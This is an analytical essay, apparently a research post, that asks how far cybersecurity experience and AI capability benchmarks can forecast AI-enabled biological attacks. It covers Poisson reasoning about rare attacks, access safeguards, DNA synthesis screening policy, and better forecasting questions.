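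Corn, in *What can cybersecurity learn from biosecurity?*, points out that people in cybersecurity have a developed understanding of threats ranging from everyday ransomware to attacks on physical systems. Discussions of biosecurity tend to focus on either catastrophe or harmless research. The range of cyber threats is useful for early warning, because defenders can learn from moderate incidents before a severe one occurs. In biology, the first clear case of AI-enabled harm could already be severe.

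The more severe the potential harm, the less accurate a benchmark has to be to justify acting on it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year. If it protects against an outbreak that would cause $1 trillion in damage, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly probability of that outbreak by 0.01 percentage points. To pay for itself against ransomware attacks that cost $0.8 million each, it has to prevent 125 of them a year. A biology benchmark can therefore justify a response even if it predicts harm much less accurately than a hacking benchmark does.

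### What rarity does to the evidence

Rare attacks also make it hard to learn whether a warning was right. Suppose serious biological attacks occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Over five years we would expect one attack, or two if AI doubled the rate. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly k attacks when μ are expected is

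P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

| Attacks in five years | Rate unchanged (μ = 1) | Rate doubled (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% |

Five years without an attack would be unsurprising if AI had not changed the rate of attacks, and would still happen about one time in seven if AI had doubled it. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50% chance should then put the probability of a doubling at 27%. That is a substantial drop, but it is far from ruling out a doubling. A single attack in those five years would be even less informative. It is slightly more likely at the old rate than at the doubled one, so it should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 42%.

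Requiring stronger evidence doesn't help much. An analyst who declared a change only after four attacks would rarely raise a false alarm, but would detect a real doubling of the attack rate only 14% of the time. The analyst would need to watch for about 45 years to have about an 80% chance of detecting the doubling and a less than 5% chance of a false alarm.

A broader definition of an attack helps somewhat. The Global Terrorism Database lists 33 biological attacks in 50 years, or 0.66 a year, most of them small. At that rate, with the same 2% chance of a false alarm, five years of data would reveal a doubling of the rate about a third of the time. But small attacks with crude methods may be weak evidence about the kind of attack that biology benchmarks are meant to help predict.

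For the largest outbreaks, a few years without one provide almost no evidence about whether the risk has risen. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a major epidemic at 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% after the virology milestone. At those rates, the chance of five years without one is 98.5% or 92.7%, and it would take about 90 such years to treble the odds in favour of the lower rate. The absence of a major epidemic since April 2025, when a model reached the milestone, therefore does not show that the experts were wrong.

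### What carries over and what probably doesn't

In biology, tests don't closely match attacks, and there are far fewer attackers than in cybersecurity. The second premise therefore doesn't hold in general, but some lessons from cybersecurity don't depend on it.

The importance of access carries over to biology. Access restrictions probably explain part of the difference between what Mythos models could do and what Anthropic found people doing with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly grades biological AI by capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. In biology, access can also be blocked at a second point, because an attacker needs physical materials as well as a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. With protected models and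 mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. These estimates are opinions, but they imply that the same capability could be about three times as dangerous without those safeguards.

The mismatch between the skills benchmarks test and the skills attackers use also carries over to biology. Hackers mostly wanted help with malware and evasion, while benchmarks concentrated on exploits. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a workshop where experts imagined misuses of AI built for monitoring disease. They found that adding the AI to a plan for designing a harmful agent made the plan less efficient than simpler alternatives. Corrupting the monitoring data or hacking the system to produce false alarms was a more plausible danger, and a virology test wouldn't measure the ability to do either. The workshop covered only one technology, so it doesn't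 show that general-purpose models are equally unhelpful.

Reporting bias is probably worse in biology, where a single company has published nearly all the known cases. If a second company began publishing, the number of known cases could double even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

Stating predictions in advance is also more important in biology. A cyber analyst who matches a milestone to the wrong incident will soon have more incidents to check, but a biosecurity analyst may have to wait decades. The laboratory trial of novices set a good example, because forecasters recorded their expectations before they knew the result.

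The length of the lead time probably doesn't carry over. The three months between a network test and a campaign reflect the supply of capable attackers, the ease of building a scaffold and the speed of online work. We can't tell from the cyber figure whether a biological lead time would be several decades, or short because one well-equipped group was waiting for exactly the help a new model gave.

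The pattern of adoption, from help with writing to ready-made attack frameworks, is unlikely to carry over either. Software is easy to copy, so a hacking method that works for one group spreads to others. With a biological method, each new laboratory has to get it working again with different people and equipment.

Some researchers also want to transfer methods of defence. *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* argues that lists of known threats won't stop new pathogens, and recommends borrowing from modern network security, which assumes that intruders will get in and focuses on resilience. The criticism of lists is sound, but assuming a breach works best where defenders can contain and repair the damage, so it can't replace prevention in biology.

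### The dispute over acting early

SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that biology scores should be taken seriously now. It compares models' cyber and biological capabilities and concludes that "the same story will unfold in biology". It notes that experts had warned for years about hacking ability and that the important thresholds in cybersecurity were comparatively clear, yet governments were still unprepared. When Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions.

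On this view, improvising would be much more dangerous in biology, because people disagree about what a dangerous capability is and the damage could spread by itself. SecureBio wants common tests, limits on unverified users, and model access for independent evaluators in place before a crisis. Testing programmes and screening laws take years to set up, so officials who wait for an attack will act too late.

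The comparison between cyber and biological capabilities is the weak part of the case. It shows that models that improve at one tend to improve at the other, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show whether misuse follows. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio itself called the connection between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question".

Sceptics start from the physical work that a biological attack requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on chatbots and specialised biological tools, and judged it early-stage, often speculative and limited in its methods. The evidence has since improved, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI for novices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites actual cyberattacks, while for biology it reports that developers no longer rule out a high risk of misuse.

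AI's help can still matter when there is a physical bottleneck. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and ten of them have the laboratory skill. If a fifth of the 1,000 have the necessary knowledge, and knowledge is unrelated to skill, two people have both. AI that gives everyone the knowledge raises the number able to carry out the attack fivefold, from two to ten, even though the other 990 still lack the skill.

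The sceptics' argument is much stronger if knowledge and skill usually go together. If nine of the ten skilled people already had the knowledge, AI would raise the number of capable attackers only from nine to ten. The main factual question in the dispute is how many skilled people lack the knowledge, and trials of novices can't answer it. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level biologists is more relevant. Their plans improved with AI, which suggests that trained people don't already know everything they could learn from a model, but the plans were still not fully workable.

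Sceptics are right that the cyber record gives little reason to believe a model's score on a biology benchmark predicts an attack. But there is a separate case for early safeguards, such as companies restricting their strongest biological models, because the possible loss is large, preparation takes time, and tests can no longer rule out that the models would provide substantial help.

### Better questions for forecasters

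Forecasters who use a capability milestone as a proxy for biological harm have too few attacks to measure that harm directly, but they can also forecast intermediate outcomes, which are events between the milestone and the harm. These events are still proxies, but they are closer to harm than a test score and happen often enough to observe within a few years.

Human trials are the best of these because they include a comparison group. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about Active Site's laboratory trial and surveyed 65 of them again after the result. Twenty-six of the 65 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk under different results of a future trial, with a median of 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without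 it, and 0.3% if the trial again found no large benefit. They expected the success rate for people with AI to rise slowly, from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030.

But a trial has to be large enough to settle the question. Researchers would need about 300 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 7% to 14%. Forecasters could also ask about individual laboratory steps, since more people complete them. They should ask about trained scientists too, whom the existing laboratory trials leave out.

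Verified misuse attempts are closer to harm, but "verified" needs a definition. Experts disagreed about whether Anthropic's five cases were weapons work, so a question about "confirmed AI-assisted weapons work" could resolve either way on the same facts. The question should specify who has to confirm intent, such as a court or a government, and what evidence must connect AI to the work. An article in Time argues that people who explore chemical or explosive attacks with AI today may be rehearsing for biological ones. Chemical and explosive cases are probably more common than biological ones, so they could show whether violent people are turning to AI, but not whether AI helps them with biology.

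Blocked synthesis orders may soon provide a third measure. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer is legitimate. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the White House policy of 5 November 2026. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. Flagged orders will go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't cover laboratories or individuals without federal funding.

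A raw count of blocked DNA orders would be misleading. The count would rise if more suppliers screened their orders, and most of the blocked customers might be legitimate scientists with incomplete paperwork. It could also fall because attackers had learned to avoid detection. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that current screening tools might miss new sequences designed by AI. A better approach would be to report how many orders investigators judged malicious per million screened and, separately, how often screening caught test orders.

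Even successful policy would leave gaps in the count. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would still get through 28% of the time. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are weak. Forecasters would therefore have to rely on national totals, because figures for each company could help attackers.

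A milestone question should also specify whether the model is tested with its safeguards on or off. On SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests, some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky tasks. Testing with safeguards on measures what the public can get from a model, while testing with them off measures what the model can do.

Each milestone question should then be paired with a question about harm, for which forecasters give two estimates for the same year, one assuming that AI reaches the milestone and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference between the two shows how much the forecaster thinks the milestone matters. The estimates can also expose inconsistencies. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a higher median risk for AI that matched top virologists on a written test than for AI that let half of non-experts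 synthesise influenza. The second ability is far closer to an attack, so its estimate should have been much higher. The experts may have treated the test as a sign of rapid general progress, which would make their estimate a poor measure of how much the tested skill adds to the risk.

Intermediate outcomes make such estimates easier to examine. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory trial will find a large benefit if AI reaches a milestone, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the yearly risk of an outbreak is 0.7% after such a finding and 0.3% otherwise, as in Parry and colleagues' survey, then the overall risk is 0.3 × 0.7% + 0.7 × 0.3% = 0.42% with the milestone and 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.34% without it. The milestone then raises the risk by about a quarter, far less than fivefold. The calculation assumes that the milestone affects risk only through the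 kind of help the trial measures, so help for trained scientists would need a separate estimate. Within a few years, researchers could check the forecasts about the milestone and the trial. Only the last step, from trial result to outbreak, would still depend on expert judgement.
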